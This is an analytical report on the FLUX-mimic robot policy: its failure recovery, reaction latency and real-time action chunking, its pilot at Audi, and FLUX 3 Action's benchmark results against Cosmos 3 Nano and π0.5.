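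The tests also left out other policies built on video models. Comparing FLUX-mimic with mimic-video or DreamZero on the same tasks would show whether FLUX 3 is a better backbone than earlier video models, which the comparison with π0.5 cannot show. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer candidate, a 6-billion-parameter model that predicts the shapes and identities of objects along with video and actions. The paper reports that the model ran faster than π0.5 and did much better than the strongest baselines on real two-armed tasks. Runway's *Praxis-1* describes another newer candidate, a robot model with downloadable weights, built on the company's own video pretraining.

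### Recovering from a missed grasp

Black Forest Labs claims that FLUX-mimic "naturally recovers from failure", so a robot that misses a grasp tries again and completes the task. The company argues that no set of demonstrations can cover every possible mistake, so "recovery that was never demonstrated" has to come from what the video model has learned about how the world behaves.

The robot probably does recover in this way. Air Street describes a robot in Audi's Production Lab that missed its grasp, tried again and then seated a control unit in its fixture. But Black Forest Labs doesn't report how often this happens or give evidence that the demonstrations contained no recoveries.

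mimic's earlier system could also recover, without a video backbone. Nava and colleagues, whose training data included recordings of corrections, scored the policy in two ways. The stricter score counted any mistake as a failure, and the other allowed the robot to correct itself. Allowing corrections raised the success rate from 66.7% to 93.3% for picking up bread, from 41.7% to 75% for sorting bottles and from 12.5% to 37.5% for inserting batteries. When the team left the recordings of corrections out of the training data for the bread task, the success rate was at most 56.7%. In that system, recovery depended heavily on demonstrations of recovery.

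FLUX-mimic's demonstrations may contain similar material. Chisari and colleagues do not say whether their recordings include deliberate corrections, but several of them also worked on the earlier system. An operator steering a robot hand through 40,000 recordings will also sometimes miss a part by accident and pick it up on the second attempt. People in the wearable-camera footage used to train the backbone will do the same.

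A missed grasp is also one of the easiest mistakes to recover from. If the hand misses the strut cover and leaves it in the bin, the scene looks much as it did at the start. A policy that chooses its next movements from recent camera images can reach for the cover again without having learned anything about failure. Recovering from a control unit wedged at an angle in its fixture is harder, because the robot has to pull the unit out or turn it, and successful demonstrations may never include that movement.

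To test the claim, mimic would first have to remove every demonstration in which someone makes and corrects a mistake. If the recovery is supposed to come from general video, mimic would also have to remove such recordings from the industrial footage used to train the backbone. The team could then train FLUX-mimic and a policy without video pretraining on the remaining demonstrations, and start both from the same failed states. These should include states that resemble the start of the task, such as an empty hand above the bin, and states that don't, such as a cover lying upside down in its slot or a control unit stuck halfway into the fixture.

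If both policies recovered equally well from the first kind of state, retrying the task would be enough to explain the recovery. If FLUX-mimic recovered clearly more often from the second kind, that would support Black Forest Labs' explanation. About 40 trials of each policy would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as a 70% recovery rate versus 40%.

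## Running fast enough to control a robot

When a robot starts an action chunk, the camera images used to compute it are already out of date. If a policy takes 100 milliseconds to compute a chunk while a part moves at 10 centimetres per second, the part will have moved 1 centimetre since the images were taken. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added controlled delays to a simulated robot that handled targets moving at this speed. A delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task, but only from 86.5% to 74% on another. Old images did the most harm when the robot had to be precise, and pauses between chunks when it had to keep moving.

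When only the robot is moving, a delay mostly just lengthens the task. The parts in FLUX-mimic's published tests lie still until the robot touches them, so speed probably matters most after contact, when a cable springs back or a foam cover slips.

### What the 101 milliseconds cover

Black Forest Labs reports a reaction time of 101 milliseconds for the complete robot system. The backbone takes less than 80 milliseconds of that on a single RTX 5090, a high-end desktop graphics card. That leaves at least 21 milliseconds for reading the cameras, running the action decoder, passing data between programs and sending commands to the motors. The company says mimic sped up all these stages but doesn't give a time for each. It is also unclear whether the 101 milliseconds end when the motors receive a command or when the hand moves.

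*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives a more detailed breakdown for π0.5. The total delay on a stationary robot was 108.8 milliseconds: 97.4 for the model, 6.9 for the network connection, 1.4 for resizing the images and 3.0 for other work. On a mobile robot with a weaker onboard computer, the model took about as long, but the rest took 42 milliseconds instead of 11. FLUX-mimic runs locally on one graphics card, according to Humanoid.Guide, so it avoids the delay of a connection to a datacenter.

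### Why the backbone sets the limit

FLUX-mimic's backbone runs one denoising step, whereas a video generator needs many. If each step took 80 milliseconds, ten steps would take 0.8 seconds and fifty would take 4. A generator also has to convert its tokens back into pixels, which a robot doesn't need. In *EWAM*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) removed this conversion from their robot policy and cut the time per chunk from 1,668 to 1,128 milliseconds.

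The action decoder still takes several steps, but they can all use the same backbone features, so the computer calculates them once and stores them. In *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), a 40-layer backbone took 84.8 milliseconds on an older RTX 3090 card, and ten decoder steps took 163.4 milliseconds. Running the backbone once per step would have taken almost 850 milliseconds.

In a single pass, a graphics card can process many tokens at once, but it must process the layers in order because each layer uses the previous one's output. Black Forest Labs therefore says FLUX-mimic's delay depends mainly on the number of layers, and presents the smaller backbone that Self-Flow allows as an advantage. Simplifying the decoder can remove only part of the delay. When *Let It Be Simple* (2026) reduced the decoding in π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to one step, processing the images and instruction took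 83% of the remaining time.

A deep decoder can also be slow. In the November version of FLUX-mimic, each denoising step passes through as many decoder layers as the backbone has. If the decoder took ten steps in about 20 milliseconds, each step could last only about 2 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues measured 1.9 milliseconds per step for π0.5 on an RTX 5090, but 37.1 for Fast-WAM, whose decoder also has one layer for each backbone layer. To react in 101 milliseconds, the November version would need a very narrow decoder, few steps or a backbone that runs in well under 80 milliseconds. Chisari and colleagues do not give a delay for that version, so the July figure may not apply to it.

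### Real-time chunking

The simplest way to use action chunks is for the robot to carry one out, then stop and wait for the next. These pauses slow the robot down and make its motion less like the demonstrations, in which the operator kept moving. The computer can instead prepare the next chunk while the robot moves, but the two chunks may not fit together. For example, the current chunk might take the hand over an obstacle and the next one under it. Switching halfway would make the arm jerk, and averaging the two paths might steer it into the obstacle.

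Black, Galliker and Levine introduced real-time chunking in June 2025 to join the chunks smoothly. It works as follows:

1. After the robot has carried out a set number of actions, the computer takes the latest camera images and starts calculating a new chunk. The robot continues with the current one.
2. The computer estimates how many actions the robot will complete during the calculation, based on the longest recent delay. This number is d.
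3. The new chunk can't change those d actions, so the computer treats them as fixed and uses them as the start of the new chunk.
4. The computer generates the rest of the chunk to follow on from them, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the current one where they overlap, and adjusts the direction to reduce the difference.
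5. When the new chunk is ready, the robot skips its first d actions, which it has already carried out, and continues from there.

The comparison in step 4 gives each action i a weight Wᵢ, counting from i = 0. For a chunk of H actions, with a new calculation every s actions, the weights are

Wᵢ = 1 for i < d

Wᵢ = cᵢ(e^cᵢ − 1)/(e − 1) for d ≤ i < H − s, where cᵢ = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)

Wᵢ = 0 for i ≥ H − s

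With H = 20, s = 8 and d = 2, the first two actions have a weight of 1. The third has 0.78, the seventh 0.23 and the twelfth 0.005, and the last eight have 0 because the old chunk doesn't extend that far. The new chunk therefore follows the old plan at first, but its later actions can depart further from it in response to the latest images.

The team tested the method with π0.5 on six real tasks, including striking a match and plugging in a network cable, in 480 trials across all methods. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay did not reduce the robot's rate of progress with real-time chunking, but steadily reduced it with stop-and-wait. With either added delay, averaging overlapping chunks made the arms shake so much that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

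The adjustments in step 4 raised π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, and *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) measured a 79% increase in its own setup.

### The version FLUX-mimic uses

FLUX-mimic uses a later version that moves this work into training. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*. For each training example, the computer picks a random delay d. It gives the decoder the first d actions from the demonstration without noise and marks them as clean. It adds noise only to the remaining actions and measures the training error only on those. The decoder learns to continue a movement that has already begun, so it needs no adjustments when the robot is running.

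This version had a total delay of 108 milliseconds with π0.6, another Physical Intelligence model, compared with 135 for the original method. The two were about equally fast and successful at making espresso and building cardboard boxes. In simulation, the training-time version did better at delays of two or more actions and very slightly worse at shorter ones.

One drawback is that engineers have to anticipate the range of delays during training. Another is that the decoder receives only the d fixed actions, without the gradually weaker guidance from later ones. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) adds a similar gradual transition back into training.

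Chisari and colleagues used real-time chunking for every policy they tested, including π0.5 and the single-task policies, so it does not explain FLUX-mimic's higher success rates with the hands.

### Timing one action chunk

With the November settings of 15 actions per second, a chunk of 20 covers 1.33 seconds, and the eight that the robot carries out cover 0.53 seconds. Each action lasts 67 milliseconds, so a delay of 101 milliseconds uses up about one and a half actions. If the robot can switch only between actions, it has to wait for two. With a new calculation every eight actions, the sequence would be:

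| Time since the camera images | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The computer starts calculating chunk B while the robot continues with chunk A |
| 101 ms | Chunk B is ready, halfway through an action from chunk A |
| 133 ms | The robot switches to the third action of chunk B |
| 533 ms | The computer takes new images and starts calculating chunk C |
| 667 ms | The robot finishes the tenth action of chunk B and switches to chunk C |

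The robot normally uses the third to tenth actions of chunk B and discards the last ten. If a calculation takes unusually long, the robot can use these spare actions to keep moving for up to another 0.67 seconds.

The motors receive 30 commands per second on the Franka arms and 100 per second on the Trossen arms, which is more often than the policy predicts actions. For each command, the Franka software sends the predicted action closest in time, so it sends each one about twice. The Trossen software fills in values between predictions. If the policy predicts joint angles of 10° and 12° for two successive actions, the commands between them rise by about 0.3° each. The movement takes the same time, and the extra commands contain no newer information from the cameras. If the robot can switch chunks at any command, chunk B takes effect after 133 milliseconds on the Franka arms and 110 milliseconds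 on the Trossen arms.

### How quickly the robot reacts to a surprise

If a part slips just before the computer takes the images for chunk B, the robot can respond after 133 milliseconds. If it slips just afterwards, the robot can't respond until chunk C, after 667 milliseconds. The average over all possible moments is 400 milliseconds. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of range for any policy that works this way, from the computing delay alone to the computing delay plus the time between calculations.

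The 101-millisecond figure is therefore close to the best case with the November settings. A part slipping at 2 centimetres per second would move 0.8 centimetres before the robot responded in the average case, and 1.3 centimetres in the slowest. A part in free fall would drop almost 80 centimetres in 400 milliseconds, so the robot could not catch it and would have to pick it up again.

Black Forest Labs describes the backbone's 80 milliseconds as "on the same order of magnitude as human visual reaction time". People typically take 200 to 250 milliseconds to press a button after a light appears, but that includes both seeing the light and moving the finger. The robot's average of 400 milliseconds is a fairer comparison, and it is slower.

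FLUX-mimic could start a new calculation every two actions, which would reduce the average to 200 milliseconds. However, more frequent calculations don't always help. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had π0.5 pick cubes from a conveyor belt. One trained version worked best with a new chunk every 5 actions, and another with a new chunk every 15. The second version barely moved at the start of each chunk, so replacing its chunks too soon kept it from moving much at all. Smooth joins between chunks also mattered. Real-time chunking did as well as the method from *FASTER*, which delivers the first actions of a chunk sooner.

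### Comparison with π0.5

Several measurements are available for the RTX 5090:

| Policy | What the time includes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, hand-optimised | Model | 17.6 ms |
| π0.5, 5 or 10 denoising steps | Model | 50 or 60 ms |
| FLUX-mimic | Backbone only | Under 80 ms |
| FLUX-mimic | Complete robot system | 101 ms |
| Fast-WAM, 5 or 10 denoising steps | Model | 216 or 401 ms |

The hand-optimised figure comes from an independent developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *Real-Time Inference on Thor & RTX*. Wang and colleagues measured both π0.5, at 50 and 60 milliseconds, and Fast-WAM under the same setup. The numbers of cameras and predicted actions vary between the sources, so small differences in timing mean little.

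FLUX-mimic is fast for a policy with a video backbone, but π0.5 is probably still faster. The fairest comparison is between π0.5's complete model and FLUX-mimic's backbone and decoder, which together take less than 101 milliseconds. But with a new chunk every 533 milliseconds, saving 50 milliseconds would shorten the average reaction time by only about an eighth.

### Reaction time and task time

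To keep up with a production line, a robot has to finish each part quickly enough. With stop-and-wait, FLUX-mimic would pause for 101 milliseconds after every 533 milliseconds of movement, so a 20-second task would take almost 24 seconds. Real-time chunking removes these pauses, and Black, Galliker and Levine found that it let π0.5 complete the same motion 20% faster. Once the pauses are gone, reaction time barely affects how long each part takes, so halving the computing time would save almost nothing on parts that lie still.

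The remaining time depends mainly on how fast the robot moves and how often it has to retry. A policy trained by imitation tends to move at the operator's pace. Engineers can play its actions back faster, which saves time and sometimes helps the robot handle moving objects. When Li and colleagues raised the rate from 20 to 30 actions per second on their fastest belt, the success rate of their best method rose from 13% to 93%, with 15 trials at each rate. Faster movement also leaves less time to correct a part that is going in crooked, so it could make tight insertions less reliable.

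Suppose a line delivers a part every 60 seconds, and the robot needs 45 seconds per part, plus 10 for each missed grasp. It can keep up after one miss, but a second makes it 5 seconds late. Chisari and colleagues report no task times. Their limit on being stuck is 30 seconds, so a robot could lose 25 seconds on a difficult grasp and still pass, but it would hold up this line.

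## What the Audi deployment involves

News reports, a photo caption and company statements connect mimic's robots at Audi with car doors, rubber seals and electronic control units. Neither Audi nor its partners have published a list of the jobs the robots do there. Black Forest Labs gives a longer list of tasks, but for factories in general.

### Which tasks belong to Audi

Black Forest Labs says mimic deployed FLUX-mimic in four kinds of "real factory use cases": kitting parts into trays, inserting electronic control units into tight fixtures, assembling components, and handling soft materials such as seals and cables. Black Forest Labs does not say which of these take place at Audi. The list closely matches the four tasks mimic later tested with BMW, so some of it may describe work for BMW.

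Christoph Schneider of the Audi Production Lab said that FLUX-mimic robots had solved "complex soft-body manipulation work", but didn't say which part they handled. All About Industries' *ETH Spin-Off Brings AI-Assisted Fine Motor Skills to Audi Production* includes a photo from mimic and Audi with a caption about autonomous work in car door assembly. Humanoid.Guide also mentions door assembly at Audi and calls it a test.

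| Task | Evidence that robots do it at Audi |
|---|---|
| Fitting seals | RoboHorizon reported it in February 2026, before the launch of FLUX-mimic. Schneider's remark about soft parts could refer to the same job. |
| Routing cables | None specific to Audi |
| Kitting parts into trays | None specific to Audi. mimic tested this task in July, but not necessarily there. |
| Inserting control units | The investor Air Street describes a robot doing this in the Production Lab. |
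| Assembling components | All About Industries and Humanoid.Guide mention car doors, but not which components the robot fits. |

### The robot of February 2026

Robotic Gizmos quotes a social media post of 24 February 2026 about a two-armed mimic robot on Audi's production lines. RoboHorizon reported that the robot was installing sealing strips. *We are entering the fundamental model moment for industrial robotics*, a post on the blogging site Steemit, more specifically describes a rubber seal on the frame of a car door. If that is right, the door assembly in the July photo may be the same job.

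A few weeks later, Andreas Kühne, who manages Audi's AI programme for production and logistics, described the partnership in *AI @ Audi*, a talk at ETH Zurich on 17 March (Kühne, 2026). He presented the "deployment" of mimic's hands on standard industrial arms as an example of AI robotics at the company. His slides list fine assembly as the field of use and describe the robots as adapting in real time to variation in parts, tolerances and flexible material, but they don't name a plant or a model.

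The February reports don't name the model either. They call it "pixel-to-motion", meaning one network turns camera images directly into movements, without a separate program to locate the part and plan a path. That description fits mimic-one, mimic-video and FLUX-mimic equally well. The Steemit post claims the model started from pretrained video models, which would point to mimic-video, but a personal blog is weak evidence.

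mimic-video is still the most likely candidate. Pai and colleagues had published it two months earlier and had tested it on a two-armed robot with mimic's hands, although only on packing tasks. An early FLUX-mimic is also possible, because Black Forest Labs gave mimic access to FLUX 3 before its release and has not said when. Until mimic names the February model, the work on seals is evidence that its robots can do the job, but not that they need FLUX 3 to do it.

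### Why a door seal is hard for a programmed robot

A rigid part is fairly easy to put exactly where a programmed robot expects it. Three numbers describe its position and three its orientation, and a fixture can hold all six constant.

A rubber seal can also bend, twist and stretch anywhere along its length, so the position of each section depends on what the robot has already done to the others. MoveTheNeedle.news describes the same difficulty with cables, where moving one section can shift the next. Small errors also add up. If a robot stretches a three-metre seal by 1% as it works around a door, three centimetres will be left over at the end. A robot that only repeats a path will not adjust for this, and will leave a bulge or a gap.

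A policy that receives new camera images throughout the task can adjust to how the seal is lying. With two arms, it can also guide the loose end with one while pressing with the other. But a camera may not show whether the rubber is fully seated in its channel, so the factory would still have to check the fit.

Schneider said that such work "would have been simply impossible with conventional robotics". Black Forest Labs makes a weaker claim, that tasks with flexible parts have stayed manual at Audi "largely for economic reasons". This is easier to defend because engineers can sometimes redesign a flexible part to suit a robot.

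Audi is also trying to automate work on wiring looms, the bundles of cable that run through a car. In a press release on AI in production, it describes a project called Next2OEM, in which Audi and ten partners built a demonstrator in Ingolstadt that covers every step from making the loom to installing it in the car, using connectors designed for automation. According to the release, the industry has automated less than 10% of this work. Next2OEM's approach requires changes to the product and its supply chain, whereas mimic's robots are meant to handle parts as they are.

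### What variants cost

Kühne says standard automation reaches its limits at Audi with complex environments and components, highly dynamic processes, and components that vary a great deal. Car doors are a good example of such variation. Audi's *Chameleon tongue and laser scanner*, an older text about aids for factory workers, mentions several hundred variations in the preassembly of A4 doors. In the best-equipped versions, the door trim had up to 14 connectors for windows, loudspeakers, mirrors and other equipment. People did the wiring, and two cameras checked that they had connected every cable.

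Invented figures can illustrate the effect on costs. Suppose one door variant goes into 2,000 cars a year and a robot saves a minute of work on each. At €60 per hour of labour, the saving is €2,000 a year. If an engineer needs 80 hours at €100 an hour to adapt a conventional cell to this variant, the €8,000 cost takes four years to recover, and the company may have changed the door by then.

Now suppose that a learned policy needs two hours of demonstrations, which take six hours of staff time and cost €360. Suppose also that the robot fails on 450 of the 2,000 cars, about FLUX-mimic's failure rate in the BMW experiment after two hours of data, and that each failure takes up one minute of a worker's time. The yearly saving falls to €1,550, but it still covers the cost of the demonstrations in about three months.

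The example leaves out the robot, the computing time for training and the trials needed to approve each new policy. It also exaggerates the disadvantage of the conventional cell, because one program can often cover many variants that differ only slightly. The comparison depends mostly on how many variants a learned policy can handle without new recordings. Neither mimic nor Audi has published a measurement of this.

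### The Audi Production Lab

Schneider works at the Audi Production Lab, or P-Lab, which tests manufacturing technology before Audi uses it on a large scale. According to an older Audi profile, the lab is in a hall in Gaimersheim, a few minutes' drive from the Ingolstadt plant. Audi founded it in 2012 because it had no way to try out new technologies properly before assessing them.

In a later interview with Audi, the lab's head, Henning Löser, describes its staff as "translators between innovation culture and production reality". The core team has more than 20 people, and colleagues from production and logistics join for individual projects. Löser says large-scale production has to be stable, which rules out experimenting there, whereas in the lab 999 out of 1,000 attempts might fail. One of the lab's current aims is to let people teach robots instead of laboriously programming them.

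The older profile describes how a technology moves from the lab into a plant:

1. The team tests it in the lab.
2. It runs smaller pilot projects.
3. It tries the technology in a "real lab" at a plant, where faults that appear only in use can come to light.
4. The technology moves into mass production.

Before the last step, the team examines uptime in daily use, servicing plans and maintenance staff training. Production employees also have to say that the technology helps them. Löser gives the target as "99.9 percent reliability". For a machine that runs around the clock, 99.9% uptime allows about a minute and a half of downtime a day. Uptime differs from the success rate per part, since a robot can run all day and still drop one cover in twenty.

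Some projects complete all four steps. One example is Edge Cloud 4 Production, which the lab developed to replace control computers beside the machines with software on central servers. Audi now uses it in the body shop for the A5 and A6 in Neckarsulm.

Modular assembly worked in the lab and reached a test at a plant, but it never entered regular production. The plan was to replace parts of the assembly line with separate stations, so that cars with different equipment could take different routes. Like FLUX-mimic, it was supposed to make a large number of variants manageable. Audi announced that the lab was preparing it for mass production, starting with the preassembly of interior door panels in Ingolstadt. According to Löser, Audi decided against it after a cost-effectiveness analysis showed that it would not bring the hoped-for benefit.

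According to Air Street, at least one robot running FLUX-mimic is in the lab, which is the first step. The February reports mention production lines, which would suggest a later step, but don't identify a line.

### "Testing", "deploying" and "want to prove"

The parties describe the same project in noticeably different terms:

| Source | Wording in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Schneider, Audi | Audi "has been testing and deploying FLUX-mimic" |
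| Black Forest Labs | The robots "have been tested and deployed at Audi"; FLUX 3 is "driving robots on a production line" |
| Gravert, mimic | The partners "want to prove" that FLUX-mimic can meet Audi's demands "on real production lines" |

Gravert's "demands" are three conditions he lists earlier in the statement printed by Robotics 24/7. The automation must be flexible enough for unstructured tasks, reliable enough for continuous operation, and possible to integrate without months of engineering. If mimic still wants to prove that it can meet these conditions, it has presumably not yet done so to Audi's satisfaction. Schneider also ends his statement with "validating these innovations in real-world production environments".

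These statements are compatible if "deploying" means installing the system on a robot and running it on Audi's parts. Engineers often use the word this way, and it would cover a pilot project. Kühne's slides also referred to a deployment in March, four months before the launch of FLUX-mimic, so the use of the word in July does not indicate a new stage. Black Forest Labs puts Schneider's "testing and deploying" in the past tense, which makes ongoing work sound finished.

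Salivio writes that Audi has "moved beyond evaluation", but the article's quotations don't support this, and its next sentence describes Audi as using the work to assess what learning-based robots can do. All About Industries presents the use at Audi as proof that FLUX-mimic is more than a lab study, although Schneider works for the lab. Most likely, Audi was running a pilot in July and had not approved the system for series production.

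Later news does not show that this has changed. mimic's main publication since the launch, the November paper, is with BMW. Audi's newer announcement concerns a different supplier, Agile Robots of Munich. Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026) reports that the Production Lab is testing the company's mobile humanoid, Agile ONE. The companies announced the project on 21 October and call it a proof of concept.

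The Agile ONE robots are supposed to take components out of bins and arrange them in the order assembly stations need them. This work is in Ingolstadt, as Christa (2026) also reports in *Agile Robots testet mobile Humanoide bei Audi*. The task resembles the kitting that Black Forest Labs lists for FLUX-mimic, so Audi has evidently not settled on one supplier for this type of work. But a mobile robot can also fetch parts from different places, which mimic's fixed arms can't do, so the two systems may not be direct competitors.

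### How to judge a factory deployment

A pilot and a production system can look identical in a short video. The following facts would distinguish them:

| Measure | Published about mimic's robots at Audi | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robots | The February reports describe one two-armed robot. | How many run FLUX-mimic |
| Site and shift | Air Street mentions the Production Lab. | Any plant, line or shift |
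| Parts per hour | Nothing | The robot's rate and the rate that the line requires |
| Human interventions per hour | Nothing | How often a worker helps, and for how long |
| Scrap | Nothing | Damaged parts, and faults found later in assembly |
| Hours without a stop | Nothing; Gravert names continuous operation as something to prove | The longest and the average run |
| Time to set up a new variant | Only general claims by mimic | Time from a new part's arrival to approved operation |
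| Safeguards around people | Nothing | Fences, limits on speed and force, and safety approval |

Audi publishes some of these figures for systems in regular use, though companies often keep them confidential. Its press release on Edge Cloud 4 Production names the plant and the car models, and reports around 100 connected robots, three shifts and several hundred car bodies a day. A similarly detailed announcement about FLUX-mimic would be much stronger evidence of series production than the word "deployed".

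**Interventions and stops.** A success rate that sounds high can still mean frequent interruptions. Suppose that a robot handles 60 parts an hour over an eight-hour shift, or 480 in total, and that a worker has to step in after each failure. If failures are independent, the chance of a shift without any is the success rate multiplied by itself 480 times:

| Success rate per part | Average time between interventions | Chance of a full shift without one |
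|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 minutes | Practically zero |
| 99% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 17 hours | 62% |
| 99.99% | 167 hours | 95% |

At the 95% that mimic reported for kitting in July, a person would therefore have to stay nearby throughout the shift. That could still be worthwhile if one worker can look after several robots and fix each problem in seconds.

A factory can also measure reliability much more precisely than a lab test with 20 trials. A robot with a true success rate of 99.9% would have only a 5% chance of handling 3,000 parts without a failure, so a failure-free run of that length would be good evidence that the true rate is at least 99.9%. At 60 parts an hour, the run would take 50 hours, or just over six shifts. If Audi has run the robots in regular production for even two weeks, it probably has enough data to tell whether they reach that rate.

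Reaction time has little effect on cycle time, which is how long the robot takes to finish one part and be ready for the next. All About Industries nonetheless infers from FLUX-mimic's 101-millisecond reaction time that the model can meet the cycle times of modern production lines.

Some failures are more serious than others. A foam cover that stays in its bin wastes a few seconds, but a badly seated door seal may let in water or wind noise and go unnoticed until a later inspection. A useful scrap figure would therefore include doors that workers had to repair further down the line, and would be compared with the same figure for doors whose seals people had fitted.

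**New variants.** Humanoid.Guide writes that deploying a new task takes "only a few hours", and mimic advertises as little as 30 minutes of robot data for some tasks. Neither figure refers to a particular Audi part. A factory should count the time from the new part's arrival until the robot may work on customers' cars, including recording, training, testing and fixing any failures.

FLUX-mimic's decoder currently needs recordings that include the robot's commands. Video demonstrations alone are therefore not enough to adapt the robot, although All About Industries suggests that a few will be. According to Humanoid.Guide, mimic plans in future to let users instruct the robot with videos or pictures of the desired result.

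**Safety.** Audi has not published information about safeguards for mimic's robots comparable to what it released about an earlier robot. AudiWorld's *New human-robot cooperation in Audi’s production processes*, a repost of an older company announcement, describes a robot that worked beside people without a fence in final assembly in Ingolstadt. According to the announcement, the employers' liability insurance association certified the technology.

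An emergency stop could not rely on FLUX-mimic itself. According to the Production Lab's profile, robots in a safety cell there must switch off within ten milliseconds, about a tenth of FLUX-mimic's reaction time. A policy trained on demonstrations is also not guaranteed to recognise a person's hand. The robot would need a separate safety controller, or a barrier that keeps people out of its reach.

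### What Audi says about employees

Audi presents its AI robots as help for its workforce. Schneider said that FLUX-mimic could have "a major impact in assisting our employees", and also cited efficiency and flexible automation. According to mimic's press release, Audi's long-term vision is a factory where AI and robots are a "partner for employees" and take over repetitive and physically demanding work. Gerd Walker, Audi's board member for production, makes a similar point about robots in general in Audi's own release on AI, which does not mention mimic.

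The clearest example in that release is from the body shop in Neckarsulm, where an AI system finds weld spatter on the underside of car bodies and marks it with light. Since a recent upgrade, a robot arm also grinds the spatter off, which is physically demanding work for a person. Audi has not said whether fitting seals or control units is similarly strenuous, or whether it chose those tasks mainly for their cost.

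Kühne's slides list lower production costs among the benefits of AI, along with making Audi more attractive to employees. They also list workers' concerns and acceptance as a challenge. Audi responds with one-day workshops in which departments learn about AI and look for uses in their own work. The workshops may build trust, but they don't determine what happens to the people who now do the work a robot takes over. A robot that saved a minute of labour per door would save Audi money only if the company then needed fewer working hours or used the time for something else. In its statements on mimic, Audi has not said which it plans or how many jobs the robots could affect.

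The robots also create some work, because people have to record demonstrations and deal with failures. RoboHorizon reports that "skilled operators" wear mimic's recording devices to teach the robot, but does not specify whether these operators are Audi production workers or mimic staff.

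## The same backbone on other robots: FLUX 3 Action

mimic and its partners produced all of FLUX-mimic's published results, and the best ones come from robots with mimic's own hands. FLUX 3 Action allows a broader check of whether FLUX 3 is useful for controlling robots. Black Forest Labs released this 7-billion-parameter derivative of FLUX 3 in September 2026, and anyone can download its weights and code. Its main results come from a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper, a setup that many robotics labs own.

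### Predicting video and actions together

Black Forest Labs described two ways to get actions from FLUX 3 when it launched the model in July. One is to attach a decoder, and the other is to train the model to output actions itself. FLUX-mimic uses a decoder, which fully denoises the actions after the backbone has taken one denoising step on the video. FLUX 3 Action denoises the future video and the actions together, and each prediction covers 2.13 seconds of movement.

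Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano, its closest competitor at launch among models with downloadable weights, works in a similar way. Nvidia released the 16-billion-parameter robot version on 31 May 2026, according to its *Cosmos3-Edge-Policy-DROID* (2026). Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* points out that such a model can output a video of what the robot's cameras should record if the robot carries out the predicted actions. After a failure, an engineer could check this video to see whether the model predicted the wrong outcome, or predicted the right outcome but generated the wrong movements to reach it.

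The drawback is the amount of computation. Video adds many tokens to every pass through the network. Akbari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also report in *Flash-WAM* that models of this kind need tens of denoising steps, too many for real-time control.

### Three stages of training

The first stage is FLUX 3's own pretraining on images, video and sound. In the second, Black Forest Labs mixed the pretraining data with video paired with matching actions, which came from video games, footage of human hands, portable grippers and teleoperation of 14 types of robot. The details of the second stage come from Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026), which AI agents wrote from an article by the news site MarkTechPost.

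Most of these sources share one format for actions, a list of 50 numbers called EE50. A one-armed robot with a gripper uses only a few of the 50, while a two-armed robot with fingers uses many more. The shared format lets one network learn from all of them, whereas mimic trained a separate version of FLUX-mimic for each robot.

In the third stage, engineers fine-tune the model for the robot it will control. For the main tests, that robot was the Franka arm used to record DROID, the public collection of robot demonstrations.

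Le Fil IA also reports results that show how much the earlier stages matter. A model trained only on DROID succeeded in less than 1% of attempts on RoboLab-120, the benchmark described below, while one that started from the pretrained network succeeded in 11.6%. The finished FLUX 3 Action reached 42.9%. If the 11.6% model skipped the second stage, most of the final score depends on that stage's video with matching actions.

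Nvidia found a smaller effect of the same kind. It trained two policies on DROID with the same recipe and computing budget, one starting from a basic version of Cosmos 3 and the other from a version that had already learned actions in several domains. The first succeeded in 28.1% of attempts and the second in 36.8%. Nvidia calls this "clear evidence that the improvement comes from the architecture", but the two policies differed in their earlier training, so the action data is a better explanation.

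### The RoboLab-120 benchmark

A simulated test can overstate a policy's ability if its scenes closely resemble the training data. Yang and colleagues built *RoboLab* (2026) to avoid this problem. Their benchmark, RoboLab-120, has 120 tasks in Nvidia's Isaac Sim simulator, at three levels of difficulty. The tasks test three kinds of skill, and some test more than one:

- Visual tasks depend on recognising colour, size or type of object.
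- Relational tasks have instructions that involve counting, positions or several objects at once.
- Procedural tasks require the robot to stack or turn objects, or to use them in a suitable way.

Each policy normally has ten attempts per task, or 1,200 in total. NVIDIA, which runs the leaderboard, lists these success rates:

| Tasks | Number | FLUX 3 Action | Cosmos 3 Nano | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
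| All | 120 | 42.9% | 36.8% | 28.0% |
| Simple | 64 | 49.1% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
| Moderate | 39 | 39.2% | 35.4% | 31.5% |
| Complex | 17 | 28.2% | 25.3% | 13.5% |
| Visual | 84 | 35.6% | 26.1% | 23.8% |
| Relational | 42 | 49.5% | 49.3% | 33.8% |
| Procedural | 22 | 35.9% | 27.3% | 21.8% |

FLUX 3 Action succeeded 515 times and Cosmos 3 Nano 441 times. Two equally good policies would differ by that much only about 0.2% of the time, so FLUX 3 Action is almost certainly better on these tasks. Its advantage is in visual and procedural tasks. The two are level on relational tasks, with 208 and 207 successes in 420 attempts. FLUX 3 Action's lead on the complex tasks is only five successes in 170 attempts, which could easily be luck.

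The leaderboard also measures speed and smoothness. FLUX 3 Action moved the gripper at an average of 7.4 centimetres per second, compared with 5.4 for π0.5, and did so more smoothly. Generating video and actions together therefore does not have to make a robot jitter, although it did in the TAPESTRY experiments.

In the BMW tests, FLUX-mimic and π0.5 tied on the robot with grippers, but FLUX 3 Action clearly beat π0.5 on an arm with a gripper. A FLUX 3 backbone can therefore have an advantage on such hardware, though FLUX 3 Action may have done better because it had learned from many types of robot in its second training stage.

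### Which version scored what

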